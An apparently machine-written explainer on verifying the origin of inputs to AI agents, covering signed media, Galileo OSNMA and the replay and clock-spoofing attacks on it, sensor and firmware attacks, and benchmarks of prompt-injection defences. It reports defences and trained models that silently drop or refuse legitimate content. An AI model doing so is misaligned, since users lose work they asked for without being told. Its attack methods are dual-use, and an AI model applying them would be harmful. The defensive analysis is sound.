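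A recovered manifest also won't pass the original check on a re-encoded file, because the hard binding no longer matches. C2PA points out that the validator can't determine whether someone changed the file or the search returned the wrong manifest. It must reject the match in both cases. The recovered record can still help if it points to a copy of the original, which the agent can fetch and check. The agent can also ask the colleague to resend the file in a way that keeps the credential.

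### If the signature scheme itself is weak

A validator's result also assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. That assumption became less safe in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms they didn't name. Unreleased AI models found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics, so replacing a faulty program wouldn't remove them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that these discoveries were behind a warning the US National Security Agency had issued on 2 December.

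The companies also haven't disclosed how the attacks work, how much computing power they need or exactly when the models found the weaknesses. They said the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind several post-quantum schemes. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems, several years earlier than planned.

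C2PA permits certificate signatures that use versions of RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, all of which predate the post-quantum standards. The announcement doesn't show whether any of them is affected. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes, once common cryptographic software has stable support for it, but has given no date.

A broken signature scheme would be much worse for credentials than Nikon's flaw. An attacker could forge signatures for any signer that used the scheme, including the issuers on the trust list, so revoking one company's certificates wouldn't be enough. Old files would also be in doubt. A time stamp made with a sound scheme can show that a signature existed before a certain date, so the signature can still be trusted if forgery became possible only later. But that requires knowing when forgery became possible, and the two companies are withholding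 the exact dates when these weaknesses were discovered.

The risk to a payment that an agent makes today is probably small, since neither company sees an immediate threat to the public. Photographs and documents that people may need to verify in ten years are at greater risk. Their owners could have a time-stamping authority sign them again with a post-quantum scheme while the existing signatures are still credible, but the current format would first have to support such a scheme.

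## Signed sensor readings and satellite signals

An agent-controlled delivery drone acts mostly on measurements. A satellite receiver gives its position, an accelerometer and a gyroscope measure its movement, and a lidar detects obstacles by measuring distances with laser pulses. A signature can expose only some false measurements, because a sensor can validly sign a false one, just as a camera can validly sign a photograph of a forged receipt.

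Satellite navigation has the most widely used system for authenticating such measurements. Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, has more than four billion users. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) became operational on 24 July 2025. In *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), the European Space Agency (ESA) calls it the first service of its kind for any satellite navigation system.

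### A tag first and its key later

Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message containing the satellite's position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and uses the travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four or more satellites, it can calculate its position. OSNMA authenticates the navigation message.

An ordinary message authentication code (MAC) would not work here, because every receiver would need the secret key and anyone who owned a receiver could then forge messages. A digital signature on every message would avoid that problem, but OSNMA has room for only 40 bits every two seconds, so a typical 512-bit signature would use all of that capacity for about 26 seconds.

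Galileo instead uses a protocol called TESLA, in which the satellite sends a short MAC, called the tag, and later reveals the key used to compute it. Only Galileo can compute a valid tag until the satellite reveals the key, after which anyone can.

The receiver also has to check that the revealed key is Galileo's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, explain how the keys form a one-way chain. Galileo starts from a secret random key *K*(*N*) and hashes it again and again:

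*K*(*i*) = H(*K*(*i* + 1))

The chain ends in a root key, *K*(0), which Galileo signs with an ordinary digital signature. Galileo then reveals the keys in reverse order, starting from the root. A receiver can hash a new key and check that the result matches the previous one, but nobody can calculate the next key from those already public. A receiver that missed some keys in a tunnel hashes the new one repeatedly until it reaches a key it has already verified.

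Suppose a Galileo satellite begins to broadcast its orbit data, *D*, at noon. Galileo sends everything in 30-second blocks, and the one that starts at noon is block 100.

| Time | What the satellite sends | What the drone's receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | Orbit data *D* | Stores *D*, which it can't yet authenticate |
| 12:00:30 to 12:01:00 | Tag *t* = MAC(*K*(102), *D* with the time and the satellites' numbers), and key *K*(101) | Stores *t* and checks *K*(101) against the chain |
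| 12:01:00 to 12:01:30 | Key *K*(102) | Checks that H(*K*(102)) = *K*(101), recomputes the tag and compares it with *t* |

If the tags match, the receiver can confirm by 12:01:30 that *D* came from Galileo unaltered. Orbit data stays usable for much longer than this check takes, so the drone can keep navigating with data it authenticated earlier. Some satellites send no OSNMA data, but other satellites broadcast tags that authenticate their navigation data.

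To change *D* at noon without being detected, an attacker would need *K*(102) before Galileo revealed it. By 12:05 the key is public, and the attacker can compute a valid tag for any false data, but the drone will accept that data as genuine only if its clock still reads noon. The drone therefore needs its own roughly correct clock, which it can't set from the signal it is checking.

EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, says this clock must be within 30 seconds of Galileo's time, or within five minutes for a slower set of tags, whose keys arrive five minutes later than the others. If a receiver can't meet the requirement, EUSPA says OSNMA "shall not be used".

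### Genuine messages and false positions

Authenticating the message leaves the arrival time unprotected. Let *x* be the receiver's position, *x*ⱼ the position of satellite *j*, *b* the error in the receiver's clock and *c* the speed of light. The distance the receiver measures is then

*ρ*ⱼ = ‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖ + *c* · *b*

OSNMA authenticates the data that give *x*ⱼ. The measured distance *ρ*ⱼ comes from the signal's arrival time, which no tag covers. A timing error of one microsecond changes *ρ*ⱼ by 300 metres, the distance radio waves travel in that time.

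Suppose an attacker records the signals at an antenna in a harbour and retransmits them near the drone after a delay *δ*. Each distance the receiver measures is then the distance from the satellite to the harbour antenna plus the same extra amount, *c* · *δ*. The receiver's equations treat this extra amount as clock error, so it calculates the harbour's position. All the checks pass because every message, tag and key is genuine.

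OSNMA makes replay harder. Nobody can predict the tags and keys, so an attacker has to receive the signal before retransmitting it, and the copy is always late. But the delay may be only a few hundredths of a second, which a clock check with a tolerance of 30 seconds won't detect. *Detecting GNSS misbehavior leveraging secure heterogeneous time sources* (2023) says cryptography can't fully prevent such attacks and proposes comparing satellite time with other time sources. An independent clock accurate to a millisecond would expose a delay of 50 milliseconds, but not one of half a millisecond.

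The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) explains that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signal with noise. A planned addition, the Signal Authentication Service, will authenticate the ranging signal that receivers use to measure distance. This should make false arrival times much harder to fabricate, but it won't necessarily stop someone from relaying the whole signal, because the relayed copy is also authentic.

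### Attacks on the receiver's clock

The clock check compares the time in the signal with the time on the receiver's clock. Wang and colleagues point out that the two can agree and both be wrong. Some receivers get their time over the internet through the Network Time Protocol, often without authentication. An attacker who can alter that time can make an old signal look current without breaking any cryptography.

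The researchers first published their results in January 2025. They tested a software receiver and a commercial Septentrio receiver that took its time from a network server.

| Test | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live signal replayed at start-up | Septentrio | Passed with a delay of 29.5 seconds, failed with 30.5 |
| Recorded signal, 32 seconds old | Septentrio | Failed with a correct clock, passed with the clock set back |
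| Forged data with keys already public | Software | Failed with the original tags, passed with new ones |
| Jamming, then a live replay | Septentrio | Passed with delays of up to 1.4 seconds, failed from 1.5 |

The first result shows that the receiver applied too loose a limit. If its clock can be wrong by up to *B*, and the signal can differ from that clock by up to *B*, the signal can be as much as 2*B* from the true time. To keep that below 30 seconds, *B* can be at most 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues infer that the receiver ignored its clock's possible error and allowed the full 30 seconds. A tighter limit would reject more genuine signals when network delays upset the clock, and it still wouldn't catch a fast replay.

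The second result is the clearest evidence that an attacker can defeat the check by changing the clock. After the clock was set back, its time differed from the old signal's by only 0.771 seconds.

Forgery may be more serious because the attacker can choose the position, though only with a time in the past. The January test showed that keys that are already public produce valid tags for false data, which follows from the protocol's design. But it didn't include an attack on a clock, because the software receiver could not yet fetch network time.

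The fourth test targeted receivers that were already working. A receiver that loses the signal in a tunnel keeps the keys it has verified and resumes authentication when the signal returns. Wang and colleagues imitated a tunnel by jamming the signal, then replayed the signal with a delay. When the delay exceeded 1.4 seconds, the receiver assembled the pieces of each block in the wrong order and the keys failed verification.

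The recording antenna stood near the receiver in this test, so the receiver did not calculate a false position far from its true one. The weakness also looks fixable. A clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by only 60 microseconds in a minute, so a receiver that kept time through the interruption could detect a jump of a second.

In 2026 the researchers rewrote the paper. They dropped the attack on interrupted authentication and tested the clock attacks more widely, on two commercial and two software receivers. They also forged signals on a second frequency to attack receivers that compare the two frequencies. All the attacks passed authentication and gave the receivers false positions and times. This evidence is much stronger than that in the January version, but the attacker still needs a transmitter near the receiver and some way to change the receiver's clock.

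The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) covered this danger a year before the first version of the attack paper appeared. They require time synchronisation and include one annex on receiver start-up and another on further defences against spoofing. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA in force Reference Documents* still lists this edition as current.

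EUSPA says the time must come from a secure source, such as an independent clock or a secure network connection. A receiver that accepts unauthenticated network time doesn't meet that condition. The attacks therefore reveal a fault more in how manufacturers have implemented OSNMA than in the protocol. But a buyer can't easily tell where a receiver gets its time.

An independent clock drifts. GPS World's *It's Galileo time* considers a receiver that has been out of contact and can't yet trust any satellite signal to correct its clock. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so it would pass the 30-second limit after about 17 days and the five-minute limit after nearly six months. A drone that has spent the winter in storage may therefore need a secure connection before its first flight.

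ESA has tested OSNMA outdoors at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where participants expose their equipment to real jamming and spoofing. Receivers with OSNMA distinguished Galileo's messages from maliciously modified ones. OSNMA was built to stop this attack, so the result is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues. ESA doesn't say how many trials it ran or mention any attacks on the receivers' clocks.

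These limits already matter for road vehicles. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph with OSNMA. The tachograph records driving and rest times, and a driver who wants to falsify that record sits within reach of the device, so having to be nearby is less of an obstacle than it would be for someone attacking a drone.

### Authenticating a reading inside the device

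An accelerometer's readings pass through driver software and memory on their way to the drone's processor, and malicious software can replace them there. In *SensorGuard-RV*, Noori and Shepherd (2026) describe hardware that authenticates each reading before ordinary software can access it. They built a prototype with a small processor and a common accelerometer.

At start-up, trusted software sets up the accelerometer and then hands it over to a dedicated circuit. Only a restart can reverse this, so software can no longer read the sensor directly or change its settings. The circuit encrypts each reading and computes an authentication tag, using a key that no software can access. It then releases a packet

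*P* = (*s*, *C*, *T*)

where *s* is a sequence number, *C* the encrypted reading and *T* the tag. Ordinary software copies the packet through memory. At the other end, a special processor instruction checks the tag and releases the reading only if the tag is correct. The tag works like a MAC rather than a digital signature, so it proves nothing to anyone outside the device.

The instruction also stores the sequence number of the last packet it accepted and rejects any packet whose number isn't higher. An attacker can't give an old packet a new number, because the tag depends on the number. The tag also depends on a random value that the hardware generates when it takes over the sensor, so packets recorded before a restart are rejected too.

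Sequence numbers establish the order of the readings but not their age. If an attacker holds back a packet and delivers it late, the instruction will accept it as long as no newer one has arrived. This gap is serious for a drone that must correct its balance many times a second. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on age to future work, and their reported tests covered altered and incomplete tags but not replayed packets.

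Encryption and decryption took only 0.3 of the 51.9 microseconds needed for a verified reading. The prototype handled 19,015 readings a second, 5.3% more than the same processor did with ordinary software, probably because the dedicated circuit controls the sensor more efficiently.

The hardware overhead was larger. The system needed 2.6 times as many logic elements, and its estimated power consumption rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. An extra quarter of a watt is negligible compared with what a drone's motors use, but it could be too much for a small sensor that must run for years on a battery.

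The program that uses the readings must also look at a separate status flag, because the instruction returns zero when a check fails, and zero can also be a genuine reading. If the program ignores the flag, the drone may treat a rejected packet as evidence that it isn't accelerating.

### False readings with correct tags

SensorGuard-RV protects a reading from the moment the circuit receives it. Noori and Shepherd exclude attacks on the sensor itself, where sound, light or radio waves can change the measurement before it reaches the circuit. The hardware would then authenticate the altered reading.

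*SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides these attacks into two classes. One is the out-of-range attack, which uses the kind of signal the sensor is meant to measure, but at a strength or frequency outside its intended range. For example, some microphones respond to ultrasound, which people can't hear, and their circuits can turn it into an apparent voice command. A very bright light can also blind a camera.

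A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal from the one the sensor is designed to measure. A laser can make a microphone register false sound. Sound can vibrate the tiny moving parts of an accelerometer or gyroscope, so that the sensor registers movement when the device is still.

The sensor's own electronics can make such a signal more convincing. A converter measures the incoming voltage at regular intervals, and if a vibration is too fast for it, the converter records a slower one. Film makes the wheels of a car seem to turn slowly for the same reason. For a vibration of frequency *f* and a sampling rate *fₛ*, the recorded frequency is

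*f*′ = |*f* − *k* · *fₛ*|

where *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A rapid vibration can therefore reach the flight controller as a slow, plausible movement.

Many of these attacks are still hard to carry out. According to Xiao and colleagues, sound attacks on motion sensors have been demonstrated from at most 7.7 metres, and the attacker has to know the frequency at which the target sensor vibrates. Lasers have worked against microphones from 25 metres, but such distances usually require a fixed mount. Radio-wave attacks mostly need bulky, expensive equipment close to the target. A device that stays in one place is therefore at much greater risk than a drone in flight.

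A dishonest supplier can also build a weakness into a sensor. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed on 14 sensors that tampering with the analogue circuits can falsify a reading before any digital component can sign it.

### Signed firmware and trusted components

Sensors such as lidars run built-in software, called firmware, that turns raw signals into measurements. Manufacturers can sign this firmware so that the sensor runs only approved code. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) identifies three gaps in that protection. Some sensors don't check signatures. The signature usually doesn't cover calibration tables and settings, which also affect the measurements. And someone at a supplier can insert malicious code before the manufacturer signs the firmware, as attackers did with SolarWinds' updates.

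To study the consequences of malicious firmware, researchers installed modified code on a lidar sensor in a closed test environment, with help from its maker, Ouster. They then tested the sensor on an autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software. When the code cut off the lidar's output, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When the code added false objects, the vehicle swerved and abandoned its mission. When the code removed a real obstacle from the output, the vehicle hit the obstacle. The experiment doesn't show a flaw in Ouster's products, because the company's engineers helped install the code.

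Hallyburton and Pajic recommend better protection of the firmware, followed by attestation, in which the sensor proves to another computer which code it is running. Attestation would expose code added after the firmware was approved, but not code already in the approved version, because the sensor would correctly report that it was running approved firmware. They therefore also call for independent audits and careful vetting of suppliers. They haven't measured how well any of these defences works.

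A malicious component can also impersonate an honest one. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) demonstrated this in NASA's simulator for small satellites. The satellite's components exchange messages over a shared software channel that identifies the sender only by a number in the message, and any component can use any number. The researchers added a component that switched off the star tracker, a sensor that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, and sent false readings in its place. The ground station's software displayed them as valid star tracker data.

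Authentication would help a great deal here because the attack relies on faking a message's sender. Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest that every message carry a cryptographic tag, which the channel checks before passing it on. Each component would need its own key, since with one shared key the malicious component could still tag messages as the star tracker. The channel would also need rules about which components may switch off others, or the malicious component could still disable the star tracker with a correctly tagged command.

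The researchers haven't built this defence, and it would use processing time and power that small satellites can barely spare. It also wouldn't help if the star tracker itself were malicious. They ran their attack only in simulation and assumed an insider with detailed knowledge of the satellite's messages.

### Shielding, comparison and plausibility

To catch a false reading that carries a valid tag, a system needs defences for the measurement itself. Shielding and filters can keep ultrasound from reaching a microphone, or radio waves from reaching its wiring. Xiao and colleagues rate shielding as moderate in cost and upkeep, though it can make a sensor larger or less sensitive. Neither shielding nor filters can block a signal that the sensor must let in. For example, a satellite antenna can't block a replayed Galileo signal by its frequency without also blocking the real one.

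Comparing different sensors can catch those attacks. If the satellite receiver reports a jump of two kilometres in a second while the accelerometer registers steady flight, at least one is wrong. The comparison works best when the sensors fail in different ways. Two identical accelerometers may vibrate at the same frequency, and interference through a shared power supply can reach every sensor connected to it. Xiao and colleagues rate extra sensors as the more expensive defence because they can require changes to the circuit board and the control software.

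Small errors in motion sensors also add up. An accelerometer that is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone's estimated position wrong by

½ · 0.01 · *t*² metres

after *t* seconds. That is half a metre after 10 seconds but 1.8 kilometres after 10 minutes. The accelerometer is therefore good at exposing a sudden jump in the satellite position and poor at exposing a slow drift. This also limits how long a drone can navigate without satellites.

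Many systems combine their sensors through fusion, a calculation that gives more weight to readings rated more reliable, which can hide disagreements between sensors. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues on self-driving software that combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion readings were uncertain, the software relied mainly on GPS, so a false GPS signal could dominate the result. In Hallyburton and Pajic's test, by contrast, the vehicle's genuine camera readings didn't prevent the collision, probably because the software relied heavily on lidar for the shape of obstacles.

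A designer should therefore compare the readings before combining them and treat a large disagreement as a warning. With only two sensors, though, the comparison can't show which one is wrong. Some evidence suggests that comparison works in practice. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite 63 live experiments by Hägglund in which terminals for the Starlink satellite internet service withstood false GPS signals because they cross-checked several satellites.

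Physical plausibility checks compare a sensor reading with the expected value. A drone's flight controller can predict the drone's next movement from its motor commands and raise an alarm if the gyroscope reports something very different. Satellite software can compare the star tracker's readings with the orientation expected from the satellite's orbit. These checks don't need a second sensor of the same kind, and for a small satellite, the heavier calculations can run on computers on the ground.

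These checks have to tolerate some error, because wind and ordinary sensor noise also cause differences, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. If a gyroscope is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second, the estimated heading is off by 6 degrees after a minute. A malicious lidar can also produce objects that look plausible, so Hallyburton and Pajic treat such checks as a second line of defence.

The model that interprets the readings also gives some protection. Xiao and colleagues report that image and speech recognition models often tolerate limited corruption, so a crude attack on a camera or microphone may not change what the system recognises. But attackers have used optimisation to find signals that change it, much as adaptive attackers found text that defeated language models trained to resist manipulation.

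An agent's software should therefore record the result of each check separately instead of just marking a position as "authenticated". For the drone, it could store whether the Galileo message passed OSNMA, whether the receiver's clock was set from a secure source, and how far the position is from the one calculated from the motion sensors. A policy can then require more evidence for landing near people than for crossing an empty field.

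## What is lost by refusing unverified input

The simplest policy for an agent is to refuse any input it can't verify. Code can enforce this policy without judging the content, but the agent then rejects all legitimate input that nobody has signed. The amount lost depends on how much legitimate input carries a signature or other proof of origin, which varies greatly between email, pictures and satellite signals.

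### How much input can be verified today

Email has by far the best coverage. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which carries and filters internet traffic. Of the messages Cloudflare scanned from July to September 2026, 89.3% passed DMARC, 5.5% failed, and 5.3% came from domains with no DMARC policy. Cloudflare may still revise these figures slightly.

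Cloudflare also reported a much worse figure in its annual threat report (2026), where a passage about its screening of 450 million emails puts the DMARC failure rate at 46%. The company didn't explain the gap. That sample may have contained more suspicious mail, but an office considering a strict rule should measure its own inbox first. DMARCPulse's *Why half of emails fail DMARC*, a vendor's blog post, argues that many of the failures were legitimate messages.

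DMARC covers a much smaller share of domains than of messages. DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* lists a December 2025 survey by the company Red Sift that found a DMARC record on only 14.9% of 73.3 million domains. Another survey, from about March 2026, found a valid record on 52.1% of the 1.8 million busiest domains. The share of messages is probably higher because a few large organisations send most of the mail.

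By contrast, few images on news sites carry content credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, samples images from news sites every month. On 1 November 2026, its *Metawatch* (2026) found content credentials on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 sites in 122 countries.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes a July sample in which 15 of 6,845 images had credentials. Thirteen of the credentials were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and no camera maker had signed any. A rule that accepted every signed image and refused the rest would therefore have let in several that probably came from an image generator and kept out 6,830 unsigned ones.

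These figures cover only news sites, and no good figure exists for the pictures people send by email or chat. The Content Authenticity Initiative points out that Google's Pixel 10 made signing available to millions of people, but the number of phones that can sign doesn't show how many credentials reach the recipient.

There is also no good figure for the share of satellite navigation receivers that authenticate their signals. The European GNSS Service Centre describes new products with OSNMA, including a chip for wearables and asset trackers, and reports that Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels, but it doesn't say what share of receivers use OSNMA. The number of Galileo users is no substitute, because a receiver can use Galileo's signals without checking their authentication tags.

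### How many legitimate inputs a strict rule rejects

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent receives 1,000 inputs, 10 of them hostile, and that 90% of the 990 legitimate ones are signed. A rule that accepts only signed inputs rejects the 99 legitimate inputs that have no signature. If none of the hostile inputs is signed, the rule also stops all 10, so it rejects 9.9 legitimate inputs for each hostile one.

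More generally, let *N* be the number of inputs and *h* the number of hostile ones. Let *s* be the share of legitimate inputs that are signed and *q* the share of hostile inputs that are signed. The number of legitimate inputs rejected for each hostile one stopped is

*R* = (*N* − *h*)(1 − *s*) / (*h*(1 − *q*))

The table gives *R* for 10 hostile inputs in 1,000. The last row is close to the coverage IPTC found on news sites.

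| Legitimate inputs signed | No hostile input signed | Half of hostile inputs signed | 90% of hostile inputs signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 19.8 | 99 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 99 | 495 |
| 0.5% | 98.5 | 197 | 985 |

When hostile and legitimate inputs are equally likely to be signed, *R* is 99, the same as if the agent discarded inputs at random. This is a real risk with email, because a fraudster can register a domain and pass DMARC. Cloudflare classed 10.7% of the mail it scanned in the third quarter of 2026 as malicious, and the same share of mail did not pass DMARC, but the published totals don't show how many messages were in both groups.

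A stricter check, such as requiring the sender to be on the employee's contact list, is harder for attackers to pass. It also excludes every legitimate stranger, so *s* and *q* both fall.

The result depends just as much on how common attacks are. Cloudflare (2025) found that 5.6% of the emails it analysed that year were malicious. If 56 of every 1,000 emails are hostile, 90% of legitimate emails are signed and no hostile ones are, *R* falls to 1.7. But much of the malicious email aims to deceive people, and injections aimed at agents may be far rarer.

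Prompt injections seem rare on the open web. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl by Khodayari and colleagues that found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, about one per 78,000. Even if an agent could verify 99% of legitimate pages and no hostile ones, refusing every unverified page would reject about 780 legitimate pages for each injection it stopped. However, the crawl could count only the injections it detected, and someone targeted by an attacker will encounter them more often.

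Whether a given *R* is acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, give a rule for dropping suspicious text. Let *α* be the probability that the text is unsafe, *C*ₛ the cost of a successful attack and *C*𝒻 the cost of losing legitimate content. Dropping the text is better when

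*α* > *C*𝒻 / (*C*𝒻 + *C*ₛ)

For an unsigned input in the example, *α* is 1/(1 + *R*), so the condition becomes *C*ₛ > *R* · *C*𝒻. With *R* at 9.9, refusing unsigned input is worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than losing about ten messages. This assumes that every hostile input the agent accepts succeeds. If the model resists all but 2% of them, a successful attack has to do more harm than losing 495 messages. A fraudulent payment may well do that much harm, but a false calendar entry won't. Better training therefore weakens the case for refusing everything unsigned, at least when a successful attack would do little harm.

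### Tasks that need untrusted input

Suppose the employee asks her assistant to read an email from a conference organiser and add the meeting it proposes to her calendar. The date and time exist only in the email, so an origin-tracking system labels them untrusted. A strict policy blocks calendar changes based on untrusted data, so the assistant can't add the meeting. Seip and colleagues call tasks like this "impossible by construction" when untrusted data can never become trusted.

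If the system blocks the calendar entry, it fails to do something the user explicitly asked for, which is the same error as ignoring a genuine refund approval. The system could instead relax its rule for the calendar tool alone, letting untrusted data set the date and time but not invite guests or add links. An attacker could then put a false meeting in her calendar. She could delete it, but she might miss a real appointment first.

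The remaining option is to ask her to confirm the date, which works only if such requests are rare enough that she reads them.

Sometimes code can check the value without asking anyone. In an example from Seip and colleagues, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Their system can check that name against trusted sources. Code can't check the meeting time this way, because only the organiser knows it. A signature would help more here, since the organiser is the right person to propose the time. The system could accept dates from authenticated senders the user already knows and ask her about the rest.

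### AgentDyn and open-ended tasks

Most tests of origin tracking contain few tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's outside text also seldom contains useful instructions, so a defence can ignore every instruction in that text and lose little.

One benchmark has 60 new tasks about shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Each task requires the agent to replan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The benchmark combines them with 28 attack goals to make 560 test cases. The attacks appear only where a stranger could realistically write, such as in an advertisement on a web page rather than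 in the site owner's text.

They tested ten defences. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
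| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier PIGuard flagged helpful instructions as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did so less often, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the tool's entire output, including whatever the agent needed.

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models, though its strict mode had completed 36.5% of tasks on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't include a step the agent discovers only later. They found that Progent, which had already lost utility when a weak model wrote its rules, could not reliably set the right permissions for a large collection of tools, and its errors built up until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. DRIFT also starts with a plan but has a component that can approve departures from it, which probably explains why it did better.

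CaMeL completed no tasks, so its attack success rate of zero means little. Missing policies or a poor fit with the test software may partly explain its failure to complete any tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which uses the same tasks in another benchmark, leaves CaMeL out because it would need extensive policies written for each application. *AutoDojo* also classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and a fixed plan should have had some chance on those.

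Progent's score may also be too low. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran AgentDyn with Progent's policy updates switched off, which it describes as the default in the software that connects the two. If Li and colleagues used the same default, they tested Progent without the feature that lets it adapt to new steps. The score also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25.0% of the tasks with Progent and 51.7% with no defense.

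In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. That was sensible for an automated test, but it removed the usual way to approve an untrusted value. The results are therefore good evidence that strict enforcement blocks a lot of legitimate work when nobody is available to ask, but they don't show how much of that work a few well-chosen questions would recover.

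Of the defences, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, best balanced task completion and security. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, with an attack success rate of 9.0%. Llama 3.3, the model it was built from, completed only 10.0% of the tasks. Training against injections is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so some other difference between the two setups probably contributed.

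### Content that a trained model drops

Models trained to resist manipulation can also refuse input, and can do so without reporting it. Hermon and colleagues measured how often models leave out legitimate text because it looks like an instruction. An ordinary injection test can't detect this, since a model that drops a planted sentence gets the same score as one that correctly handles it as data.

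One benchmark has 1,168 examples that test whether a model obeys inserted text, treats it as data or ignores it. In one example, the model must list every university in a document, and the researchers insert a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the inserted text, one that adds Stanford to its list has treated the text as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it. The benchmark also includes translation, editing and counting tasks.

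The researchers tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings. The table shows the results of adding defences to two Llama models. One defence, DefensiveTokens, puts a few specially trained tokens in front of the prompt. A model can both process a question and answer it, so the figures in a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Obeyed the text | Ignored the text | Processed it as data |
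|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

Both defences stopped nearly all the hijacking, but DefensiveTokens did it mostly by making the model drop text. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of outputs that didn't obey the inserted text and fidelity as the share that didn't ignore it. No combination scored high on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security.

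That definition makes the trade-off look worse than it is. A hijacked answer that does nothing useful with the text still counts towards fidelity, because the model didn't ignore it. SecAlign lowered fidelity on both Llama models but raised how often they processed the text correctly, which is an improvement for someone who needs an accurate translation of a document that contains an attack.

Agents had similar trouble. In 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's action, but their fidelity was only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. SecAlign raised the security of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 72.2% to 98.0% but lowered its fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. The three commercial models did better than the undefended Llama on both measures, so a better model can improve both at once.

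Training can also recover much of the lost content. The researchers trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing the text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of the training, the model correctly processed 80.6% of the text, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed about 1% or less. The attacks were fixed, so it remains unclear whether the retrained model would withstand an adaptive one.

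These omissions are hard to notice. The University of Illinois paper *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) gives the example of a translated product review that reads fluently even though one sentence is missing. A program that rejects an unsigned email can at least record the rejection and tell the user.

### Who bears the cost

A strict rule affects some senders far more than others. Large webmail services handle authentication for their users, but a club or small firm with its own domain has to publish the right records itself or pay someone to do it.

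*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12.8 million domains and found SPF records on 56.5%, with both SPF and DMARC more common among the million most popular. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) scanned 5.5 million domains in February and found the same difference between the 10,000 busiest sites and the rest. If the finance assistant refused all unauthenticated input, it would probably reject more invoices from village hotels than from international chains.

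The example with 1,000 inputs treats coverage as fixed, but a powerful receiver can raise it. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication. Google has had stricter rules for bulk senders since February 2024, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail may reject their unauthenticated mail or put it in the spam folder. Senders comply because they need to reach Gmail's users. A single finance office doesn't have that influence, so if it refused unauthenticated mail, it would lose those messages.

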